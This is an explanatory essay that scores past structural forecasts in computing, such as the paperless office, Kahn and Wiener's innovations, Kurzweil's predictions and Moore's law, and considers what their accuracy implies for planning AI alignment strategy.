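# The track record of big predictions about computing, and what it implies for AI alignment strategy

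## What a structural forecast claims and how it can be scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which technologies will succeed, when, and with what effect. Governments, firms and investors have long paid for forecasts because factories, research programmes and careers take years to build and have to start before anyone knows the outcome. A *structural forecast* is a prediction about how a whole technology or industry will be organised, rather than about a single event or number, such as a launch date or next year's sales.

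Computing has produced many structural forecasts since the 1960s. Experts predicted that expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) would give professional advice, and that thin clients (cheap terminals that leave the work to a central machine) would replace the personal computer. Others promised a semantic web, whose pages programs could interpret, and a metaverse of shared virtual worlds. Today the most prominent structural forecasts concern artificial intelligence, and researchers who want to make advanced AI safe have to plan around some of them. How far they should trust such forecasts depends in part on how the earlier ones turned out. This is hard to establish because most structural forecasts combine several claims in one sentence.

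### Naisbitt and the word "megatrend"

The American writer John Naisbitt popularised the word *megatrend*, meaning a large, slow change that supposedly reshapes many industries at once, with his 1982 book *Megatrends: Ten New Directions Transforming Our Lives*, which sold more than 14 million copies. His evidence came from newspapers. Block's *Megatrends*, a paper that Naisbitt's firm produced some years after the book, explains the reasoning. A newspaper has roughly fixed space for news, so an editor who prints more on one subject must print less on another, and the division of space reflects what a society cares about. In the early 1970s, for example, American papers gave more and more space to the environment and less to civil rights, and in 1973 the environment overtook civil rights.

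The technique came from American intelligence analysts in the Second World War, who read German newspapers and estimated military casualties by counting obituaries. But counting was not enough to spot new trends. Block pointed out that education accounted for about 14% of newspaper articles throughout a decade in which the education issues they covered changed completely. So the firm's analysts read several hundred local papers a week and looked for similar events, and similar reactions to them, in places with no connection to each other. This version of the method relied on the reader's judgement, and an outsider could not easily repeat it.

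Even a sound reading of the newspapers yields a direction without a date or a quantity. Naisbitt's best-known trend was the shift from an industrial society to an information society, and readers usually credit him with getting it right. But it is hard to say what would have shown him wrong, because the shift had begun well before 1982 and he didn't specify what share of jobs or output it would reach by any given year. BusinessWeek's *The Office of the Future* (1975), a long article on office automation, had included a testable version of the same idea, that service industries would employ 47% of American workers by 1980.

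Block did make a few forecasts of that sort. One was that within ten years, satellite ticket printers, which print airline tickets in a company's own offices, would be as common as fax machines, and that companies would need travel agents less. Airlines got rid of paper tickets instead, but the need for travel agents still fell.

### Six kinds of claim

Block's forecast was wrong about the machine but right about the travel agent, so a single score would be misleading. It is better to split a structural forecast into its claims and score each one. Most such claims fall into six kinds, and the 1975 BusinessWeek article contains an example of each.

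| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example from 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Function claim | What people will be able to do | An executive will call up documents and mail on a desk screen |
| Trend claim | That a measured quantity will keep changing at a given rate | The stock of editing typewriters will grow 23.3% a year |
| Mechanism claim | Which technical approach will deliver the function | Terminals linked to each other and to electronic filing cabinets |
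| Industry claim | Who will supply or control the technology, or where the computing will happen | IBM and Xerox "will dictate the future" |
| Adoption claim | How many people will use the technology, and how much | Businesses will use less paper for records and letters, and will handle most records electronically |
| Timing claim | The date by which any of the others will come true | 1980 for the fall in paper, 1981 for 910,000 editing typewriters, 1990 for electronic records, 1995 for the desk screen |

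"The paperless office" became the popular name for this set of claims, but no single person in the article made all of them. George Pake, head of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), predicted the desk screen and added that he did not know how much printed paper he would want in such an office. Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little made the forecast about paper. Alan Purchase, an economist at Stanford Research Institute, supplied the typewriter figures. An editing typewriter stored keystrokes on tape, so a secretary could correct a letter without retyping it.

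### The scoring rule

A claim *held* if it was true by its stated date. A claim that came true after that date is *late*, which does not count as a success, and the record lists the later date separately. A claim that had still not come true by December 2026 *failed*. A claim too vague to be proved wrong gets no credit, even if it seems right in hindsight.

Many claims have no date of their own, so they take the date of the surrounding forecast if it has one. For example, Pake's date of 1995 can apply to the rest of the 1975 vision. If the forecast has no date either, the claim is scored only on whether it had come true by December 2026 and gets no credit for timing.

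The scoring is this strict because otherwise defenders of a late forecast could say "it came true eventually." A broad claim about what people will be able to do rarely becomes impossible, so without a deadline it can almost never be proved wrong. The date also matters because people act on it. A paper manufacturer who believed Giuliano in 1975 and closed mills to be ready for 1980 would have shrunk the business just before two decades of growth. But writing off every late forecast as a failure discards information, since Giuliano's forecast would still have been useful to somebody planning for 2010.

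### Marking the paperless office

Pake's claim about function was correct. By 1995, computers with files and electronic mail were ordinary equipment in large American offices, and he had forecast little more than that.

The mechanism claim was right in its broad form, since those computers were on networks and kept their files on disk. BusinessWeek gave far more space to a narrower version, in which the stand-alone word processor would be the starting point for office automation. In the 1980s the general-purpose personal computer took over that role, and dedicated word processors disappeared.

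The industry claim, that IBM and Xerox would control office computing, failed. Jonathan Pugh of Lexitron, which made text editors with screens, thought the two companies' marketing power would decide how the market developed, and Timothy Cronin of the equipment supplier Inforex pointed to the $1.5 billion a year they spent on research. IBM set a pattern with its personal computer in 1981, but other manufacturers copied it, and by 1995 Microsoft and Intel had more control over the office computer than IBM or Xerox.

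Giuliano's adoption claim missed its date by a wide margin. World consumption of office paper rose from 70 million tons in 1980 to almost 150 million by 1997, according to BBC News. Calvert (1987), then vice-president of a business-equipment association, wrote in *The paperless office* that offices were consuming more paper than ever. The new machines were part of the cause. Drawing on close observation of people at work, Sellen and Harper reported in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002) that e-mail raised an organisation's paper consumption by 40% on average. People could receive far more documents, and they printed them.

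American paper consumption then fell from 57 million tons in 1999 to 32 million in 2017, according to Howard and Liang (2019), *U.S. Timber Production, Trade, Consumption, and Price Statistics, 1965-2017*, and the industry's capacity to make printing and writing paper fell by almost half over the same years. Consumption per person in 2019 was nearly 60% below its 1999 level, a decline that Brandeis, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Status and trends for the U.S. forest products sector*, attribute mainly to electronic media. Shipments of printing and writing paper fell another 8% in 2025, PaperAge reported. Printing and writing paper is the right measure because Giuliano spoke only of records and correspondence. Total output is a poor guide because it includes boxes and tissue. American mills still made 66.3 million tons of paper and paperboard in 2025, according to the American Forest &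 Paper Association.

So paper use fell roughly twenty years late in the United States, and later still elsewhere. Explanations for the fall differ. Conversable Economist's *The Paperless Office* (2012) stresses the recession after 2007, which led companies to examine what they printed; North American consumption of all paper fell 24% between 2006 and 2009. Briscoe (2022), in *The paperless office twenty years later*, attributes the fall to smartphones and mobile internet, and to the time organisations need to change their habits. If Briscoe is right, the change depended on devices that nobody in the 1975 article described.

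Giuliano's other adoption claim, that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990, is harder to score. Banks and airlines already ran on electronic records by then, but ordinary offices still had filing cabinets. The shift away from paper archives was clear by 2005, when The Christian Science Monitor's *What ever happened to the paperless office?* described filing as a vanishing secretarial skill. "Most record-handling" is loose enough that the claim could be said to have come true in either 1990 or 2005, so it gets no credit.

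Six years after the BusinessWeek article, Lecht (1981) predicted a slower end to paper than Giuliano had, with less paper in the 1990s and virtually none in the 21st century. The first prediction was wrong, since American use of common office paper rose 14.7% between 1995 and 2000. The second remains open until 2100.

The rule should apply to sceptics as well. Evelyn Berezin, whose company Redactron sold text-editing typewriters, told BusinessWeek that the change would take a long time, as such changes always did, and recalled that the computer industry of the 1950s had expected the whole world to convert by 1960. She was right, but "a long time" is so vague that it could hardly have been wrong. Sellen and Harper ended their book by forecasting that offices would need paper for many years to come, which is just as vague. CMSWire reported that Sellen's view of the paperless office had changed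 by 2014, though she still would not put a date on it.

### Why old forecasts teach less than one would hope

The paperless office is one case, chosen because it is simple and famous. The next step is to collect hundreds of old forecasts and work out how often they came true. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that old forecasting exercises are difficult to learn from, and most of his reasons also apply to the 1975 article.

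Vague wording comes first on Muehlhauser's list. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score against the measured figure of about 370. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and Muehlhauser observed that the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

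Precise forecasts can also be impossible to score, because the data needed to check them may not exist. One from 1967 put the American population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15. Purchase's forecast of 910,000 editing typewriters also goes unscored, because there is no agreed count for the start or end of the period. Six years of growth at 23.3% implies that about 260,000 were in use in 1975, but BusinessWeek thought the total might reach 300,000 that year and warned that estimates varied widely.

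Few forecasters attached probabilities to their predictions. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Pake said there was "absolutely no question" that there would be a revolution in the office, while Giuliano said only that paper use "should be declining" by 1980, and nobody can now convert those phrases into probabilities.

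Another problem is the lack of a baseline. Anyone can score well by making easy predictions, so a fair test compares a forecast with a naive method, such as extending the existing trend. Muehlhauser found that old forecasting exercises rarely allowed this comparison. A rough version is possible for paper use. Someone who in 1975 had simply extended the rising trend would have been more accurate than Giuliano for both 1980 and 1990, and would have gone badly wrong only after the turn of the century.

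Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who made or funded even the best-known long-range studies never checked the forecasts. Many of the people quoted in the 1975 article also had equipment to sell, and one small supplier, Robert Hendel, accused IBM of making word processing sound complicated so that customers would think they needed IBM. Commercial interest does not explain everything, since Berezin had machines to sell too.

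Muehlhauser added that few studies could show which methods made a forecaster accurate, and that it is unclear how closely past exercises resemble the forecasts people need today. He also complained that writers cite a few old hits or a few old misses depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting. This objection applies to any history of famous predictions, and splitting forecasts into claims doesn't solve it because somebody still picks the forecasts.

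The track record is more useful for showing which parts of a forecast tend to fail. Pake's forecast about screens and Giuliano's forecast about paper appeared in the same article and concerned the same industry, but Pake's came true on time and Giuliano's two decades late. Comparing them requires no baseline or stated probabilities. One such pair proves little, but a series of them across different technologies would be useful.

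### Consensus, base rates and alignment plans

A *consensus narrative* is a structural forecast that most firms, analysts and commentators in a field repeat as settled. The agreement may be narrower than it seems. In 1975, for example, BusinessWeek wrote that everyone agreed office systems were coming, but that experts were about evenly split on whether they would come soon, so the consensus covered the function but not the timing.

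A *base rate* is how often forecasts of a given kind have come true. Someone judging a new forecast can start from that frequency and then adjust for whatever is special about the case. Muehlhauser said many of his colleagues had learned to do this, but he acknowledged that most of the forecasts they made for their grants had no clear base rate.

*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking that they do. An *alignment strategy* is a plan for which alignment research, safeguards and policies to pursue, given limited people and time.

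Nobody can prepare for every possible kind of AI, so each alignment strategy depends on some of the six claims that structural forecasts make, often implicitly. Research on reading the inner workings of neural networks depends on a claim about mechanism, that advanced AI will stay within the present *paradigm*. A paradigm is the dominant way of building AI systems, which today means large neural networks trained on text and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Rules that bind a handful of large laboratories depend on a claim about industry, because they would be much less effective if hundreds of firms could build the same systems. A programme that spends five years training new researchers depends on a claim about timing, and those researchers could be ready too late even if the programme's assumptions about mechanism and industry are correct.

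## Scored collections of forecasts made between 1890 and 1999

Since the 1970s several people have collected old forecasts, often by the hundred, and counted how many came true, a task Muehlhauser found very difficult. The success rates they found range from 3%, for the first half of one popular science book, to about 80%, for a group of forecasts about computers and communications. Some of this variation comes from real differences between forecasters and between subjects, and the rest comes from which statements the graders counted as forecasts and how literally they read them.

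### American forecasts, 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. Counting those still in the process is generous, because a prediction from 1900 that was only partly true by 1976 could count in its author's favour, whereas it would be late at best under the scoring rule used here.

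Wise found that accuracy depended weakly, if at all, on general technical expertise and not at all on expertise in the particular field. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

The forecasters Wise studied were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology. Part of this gap may arise because a forecast about effects usually needs two things to go right. If a machine has a 50% chance of arriving, and people then have a 60% chance of using it as the forecaster expects, the forecast about its effect has only a 30% chance of being right. The forecast of a paperless office failed on the second condition, because screens arrived on time but people kept printing.

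### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

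*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes Albright's procedure. Eight judges independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, a 3 that it might still arrive, and a 4 or 5 that the forecast was wrong or absurd. Albright accepted a forecast if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The judges differed greatly over how many innovations had arrived. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

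Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasting to homes, and lasers with many uses. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst rated.

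Albright asked whether Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had made computing easier to predict than other fields. That may be part of the reason the computing forecasts did well, but their wording also helped. "Pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify what kind of computer, who would make it or where it would be. The communications forecast mentions satellites, lasers and light pipes, but only after the word "perhaps". Both forecasts describe what the technology would do or how widely it would be used, and leave open how it would work. Large companies were also already buying computers in 1967. The judges did not separately score how hard each forecast had been to make.

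Unusually, Kahn and Wiener said how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considered a weaker reading but rejected it because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations that Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means chances between 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list had to be above 83%. Kahn and Wiener were right 45% of the time. By comparison, untrained people answering general-knowledge questions are typically right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

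### Reports by governments and institutes, 1964 to 2000

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), from the consulting firm Bryce Space and Technology. Open Philanthropy chose 16 reports for their rigour and relevance, including *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and the first assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. From these, Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, discarded eight as too vague, and could check 435 of the rest against what happened.

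A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. Of the 32 from *The Year 2000*, 12 (38%) succeeded, which is not far from Albright's result even though the two teams used different criteria and different selections from the book.

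The subject mattered again. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and population forecasts 41%, but only 17 of 91 economic forecasts did.

Mullins also found that forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often (36%) as ten-year forecasts (34%). But the scoring allowed larger errors for longer forecasts, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine. The similar success rates therefore do not mean that people can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

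Mullins concluded that trend analysis beats expert opinion, because forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts by expert panels 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation, the American military research institute. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on the growth of cities, which change slowly. So the difference may reflect those documents more than the methods. The RAND study was also odd in places. It forecast that soldiers would be carrying a light rocket weapon by 1984, though the bazooka had existed since 1942, and the team had to guess what the experts had meant.

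To test whether the forecasts did better than chance, Mullins calculated how often a random date would fall inside the window, assuming that the event happened at some point in a 59-year period. The forecasts as a whole comfortably beat the resulting benchmark of 21%. Mullins also reported that every individual method beat guessing, but this does not follow, because the test could only detect methods that were significantly worse than guessing. Expert panels scored 17%, below the benchmark, and the sample was too small to rule out bad luck.

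Mullins found that forecast dates were too early about as often as they were too late. This result covers only events that had happened by the time of the study. If an innovation that Kahn and Wiener predicted for 2000 still does not exist, there is no actual date to compare with the forecast, so the calculation excludes the most over-optimistic forecasts.

In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies with mainly physical effects, and the difference was statistically strong. Albright's panel had found a similar gap in forecasts from a generation earlier.

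### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Besides institutional reports, futurism includes the work of individual writers with a broad vision of what is coming. Two graders reached opposite conclusions about these writers' forecasts in 2022.

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to a common objection to planning around advanced AI, that nobody has ever been good at predicting the distant future. He paid the research firm Arb Research to grade the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they were famous for their science fiction, and he wanted to avoid picking people who were famous for having been right.

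Arb collected about a third of the three men's non-fiction, searched it for predictions about technology, and had contractors sort them into right, wrong, and a third group for ambiguous predictions and near misses. It offered readers five dollars for each entry they could show was mistaken. Most predictions had no stated date, so Arb assumed they looked as far ahead as the same writer's dated predictions did on average. On that assumption, almost all the predictions looked 30 or more years ahead. Karnofsky left the third group out of his percentages. The last column below counts it as wrong.

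| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate, ambiguous left out | Success rate, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Clarke had a similar success rate, but his correct predictions were less striking. Heinlein seemed unserious to Karnofsky, and one of his correct predictions was that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky thought the overall record "mediocre" but far from hopeless. Leech (2022) reported on Arb's work in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*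 and similarly judged the record not great, but not terrible.

Karnofsky's ranking of the three depends heavily on how hard each prediction was. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. On predictions rated 3 or lower, the three writers did about equally well in the published totals, with Asimov getting 42% right, Clarke 45% and Heinlein 42%. On the harder ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. The scorers had to guess, decades later, what would have seemed obvious in 1950 or 1964. Arb first rated Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth as one of the hard ones, then changed it to a 3. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought it more impressive than the predictions still rated as hard.

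Reviewers can score the same predictions differently. The critic Justin Rye found Heinlein's predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, while Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions*, called the same list bold and, on the whole, accurate.

### Kurzweil at 86%, 42% and 7%

Assessments differ most over the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil later counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions for 2009 as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, also rated them.

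The programmer Dan Luu graded much more harshly. For a 2022 survey, Luu took futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid hand-picking them, and marked a prediction as true only if it was true as written. Kurzweil scored 4 out of 59. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first half of *Visions* (1997), and none of the listed futurists with enough precise predictions to grade scored above 10%.

| Who graded Kurzweil | Predictions | Result |
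|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, all for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| The second group | The same list | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Luu | 59, for dates up to 2019 | 7% true |

A forecast's score can depend on how it is divided into predictions. For example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two predictions, and one of the assessors marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true, for a score of one out of two. Luu's list had a single item for this forecast, intelligent roads and driverless cars on highways, which was wrong.

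Strictness can also change the verdict on a single item. Another prediction for 2009 was that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it false because the "and" required all four sizes and only book-sized computers had appeared. A grader with a "weakly true" option might well have chosen it.

The samples differ too. Armstrong graded only the predictions for 2009, while Luu's list ran to 2019, and Kurzweil did worse on the later date. Karnofsky reports that in a 2020 follow-up, 52% of the ratings for 2019 were a flat "false". Luu objected that adding up votes is not the same as counting predictions, and that only 3 of the 105 predictions came out as true when their ratings were averaged. Using each prediction's most common rating from the same votes, 14 came out as true.

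Luu also accused Karnofsky of raising the scores by dropping near misses and accepting statements too vague to be wrong. The complaint about vague statements is the stronger one, since counting near misses as wrong lowers the three novelists' scores by 4 to 9 points. For example, Arb marked as right a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well" be used to the full, which Luu would not have graded at all. Still, Luu accepted that even with stricter counting, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did significantly better than the futurists on the Wikipedia list.

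Kurzweil's record, by contrast, looks worse when the difficulty of his predictions is considered. Luu argued that his correct predictions were mostly dull ones, such as continued economic growth and the spread of cochlear implants. This undercuts the common defense of bold forecasters, that a low success rate is respectable if the predictions were daring.

But some of the daring predictions have since come true. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 creative computers would be making art and music in every field. Luu marked this false, which was right for 2019. Image generators reached the general public in 2022, and programs that compose whole songs from a short description followed within two years. Telephones that translate between languages, which Kurzweil expected early in the century, are now ordinary, so both predictions count as late. A commenter on Armstrong's results who had graded an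 earlier batch noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, and did much better on software.

Luu instead concluded from the survey that accurate forecasters know their subject in depth. Luu's examples were an engineer with experience at Amazon and Google, who got about half of a list of short-range predictions right, and the people who wrote Microsoft's internal memos in the 1990s. Luu chose these people from memory because their forecasts had seemed good, so they are weak evidence against Wise, who found that expertise hardly mattered. Wise and Luu may also have meant different things by expertise. Knowing physics did not help Kaku make predictions about computer chips, but reading a company's own customer data probably does help people make predictions about next year's products.

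### A machine as the grader

Arb's method took about eight weeks of work, which makes it hard to repeat. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to use language models to extract and score predictions with broadly the same rubric. The trial used only one newspaper article by Asimov, which Arb had already scored. Of Arb's 14 predictions from the article, 10 matched ones the models extracted, and 7 of those received the same score.

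This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Without those adjustments, the model scored more harshly. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same article on different runs, so using a model does not remove the problem of deciding what counts as a single forecast. Today's models would presumably be more consistent, but someone would still have to choose how strict they should be.

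### Technology, effects and dates

The graders disagree so much about overall accuracy that the useful comparisons are between kinds of forecast that the same people graded in the same way. The clearest such comparison supports Wise. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. For the three novelists together, 51% of the purely technical predictions were right, against 35% of the others. Clarke supplied most of the predictions, but the gap is wider without him, at 51% against 27%. Mullins's economic forecasts did about half as well as the technological ones, though many of the economic forecasts concerned growth and income rather than any particular machine.

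The finding that forecasts were more accurate for information technology than for physical technology is almost as well supported, by Albright and by Kott and Perconti. No one knows how much of the advantage would remain in either case if the forecasts had been equally specific.

The evidence conflicts on whether forecasters are too optimistic about dates. *Futurism's Track Record*, a short post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had read many old predictions, reports the impression that futurists are good at judging what will be technically feasible, but often expect it too soon and show little ability to predict social consequences or which products will sell. Mullins found no bias towards optimism, but counted only events that had already occurred. Including events that never happened would tip the balance towards optimism.

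None of these graders used the six kinds of claim set out earlier, and "technology" in their categories combines function and mechanism, as in the forecast "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers." Nobody scored industry claims separately, so these collections cannot show whether forecasters are any better than BusinessWeek's experts were in 1975 at naming a technology's future suppliers.

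The graders also scored only forecasts that somebody had made, so developments that nobody forecast did not lower the scores. This makes futurism as a whole look better than it was.

The collections have the least data on consensus. Success rates might depend heavily on whether one eccentric or an entire industry believed a prediction, but hardly any of the graders recorded this. Arb came closest, since a 2 on its difficulty scale meant that experts already agreed, but Karnofsky's summary gives separate results only for the difficult predictions, rated 4 or 5. The same LessWrong post claims, based on one reader's impression rather than a count, that educated opinion in any period has almost always underestimated what would become feasible.

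## Forecasts that largely held: chip trends, the internet and mobile computing, 1965 to 2010

People remember the computing forecasts that failed better than the ones that came true, and a record of only the failures would make forecasters look worse than they were. The most famous success is Moore's law, which Albright suspected made computing easier to predict than other fields. Forecasts chosen because they succeeded cannot be used to estimate how often forecasts succeed, but they can show which parts of a good forecast were right and which were wrong.

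### Moore's forecast and his revision of it

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Adding components to a circuit spreads the cost of its package over more of them but also makes a defect more likely, so at any time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost of each. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put that number at about 50 and estimated that it was doubling every year. He saw no reason why the doubling should not continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

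That figure comes from repeated doubling. Moore's line started from a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen doublings give 65,536. The Computer History Museum's page *1965* notes that he had only five data points to draw it through. Moore later said, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, that he had only wanted to convey that the technology had a future, and hadn't expected much precision.

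Ten years later the most complex chips were close to the line, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) Moore split the growth into its causes to see whether it could continue. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let about 32 times as many components fit into the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but the total was about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, such as wasting less of the surface on connections. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had doubled the number of components about every 1.7 years over 16 years. Moore's new forecast was slightly more cautious, a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

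Fifty years of microprocessor data provide a test of the revised rate, a doubling every two years. According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971. Twenty-five doublings multiply that by about 33.6 million, which gives 77 billion transistors in 2021. The actual figure was 58.2 billion, so the extrapolation was a third too high, which is very good for a fifty-year forecast. The result depends heavily on the rate, however. The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, gives 25 trillion transistors, more than 400 times the actual figure.

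### Why clock speed stopped rising

Many people took Moore's law to mean that computers would keep getting faster, and for decades they did. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out why in 1974, and the National Research Council explained the argument in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, typically 1.4 per generation, and cut the voltage by the same factor. Then k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch k times as fast. The energy of one switch depends on the capacitance (how much charge the wiring holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by k and the squared voltage by k², so the energy falls by k³. Power per unit of area is the number of transistors, times the switching rate, times the energy per switch:

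k² × k × 1/k³ = 1

So a chip with twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, gives off no more heat than its predecessor.

This works only while the voltage keeps falling. In the early 2000s engineers could no longer cut it as fast as transistors shrank, partly because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by k. The product becomes k² × k × 1/k = k², and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. Designers had also been raising clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes each second) faster than the transistors alone allowed, by doing less work in each step, but they were nearing the limit of that approach. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip. Silicon Semiconductor (2004) reported in October that Intel had abandoned its planned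 4 GHz Pentium. Intel's fastest processor at the time ran at 3.6 GHz.

The industry's official forecast of clock speeds was far too high. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, as reported in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), projected 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s reach about 6 GHz, in short bursts. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, did warn that clock speed could not keep doubling with each generation and that power was becoming a problem. The roadmap allowed for slower growth but not for a near halt. Luu recalls that around 2000 even undergraduate courses covered the approaching end of Dennard scaling, while Kurzweil was predicting that computer performance would grow faster and faster.

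Transistor counts kept rising because designers found another use for the transistors, putting several slower processors on each chip. Engineers could meet the transistor forecast in any way that worked, but the clock-speed forecast depended on one physical relationship and failed when that relationship stopped holding.

### Roadmaps as targets

A new generation of chips needs new light sources, masks, chemicals, test equipment and design software. Different companies make these products, and each is of little use until the others are ready. The companies coordinated through the roadmap. By 2013, as Kahng described in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, well over 1,000 scientists and engineers were working out what each part of the industry would have to deliver, up to 15 years ahead. They called a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet a "red brick". Research funders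 used the roadmap to set priorities.

A supplier who believed the roadmap had good reason to be ready on the stated date, which made the date more likely to hold. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason. Companies sometimes moved faster than planned. The 1994 roadmap projected that dimensions would shrink to 0.7 times their size every three years, but manufacturers did it every two. Luu remembers them racing to beat the published curve.

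But people who set targets have reasons to publish numbers they don't expect to be met. The 2007 roadmap cut its forecast of clock-speed growth from 17% to only 8% a year, even though product speeds were already visibly flattening. Kahng explains that the roadmap group thought a forecast of no growth would have stalled innovation that other kinds of chip needed. By 2013 the likely figure was 4%. An outsider who read the 8% as the industry's honest expectation would have been misled, and couldn't have known it from the number alone.

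### Testing trend claims on many technologies

Moore's law could have been a lucky case, so Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory. They fitted each formula to the data before a past date, forecast the later costs and measured the error. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 work on aircraft, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

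Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close behind. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright. The two are hard to separate because production tends to grow exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every four years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by a steady rate of just over 5% a year, as Moore's law predicts. The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, because extra production speeds up the fall in cost under Wright's law but not under Moore's. These data can't show which law is right, because production rarely shrank much in any of the 62 cases.

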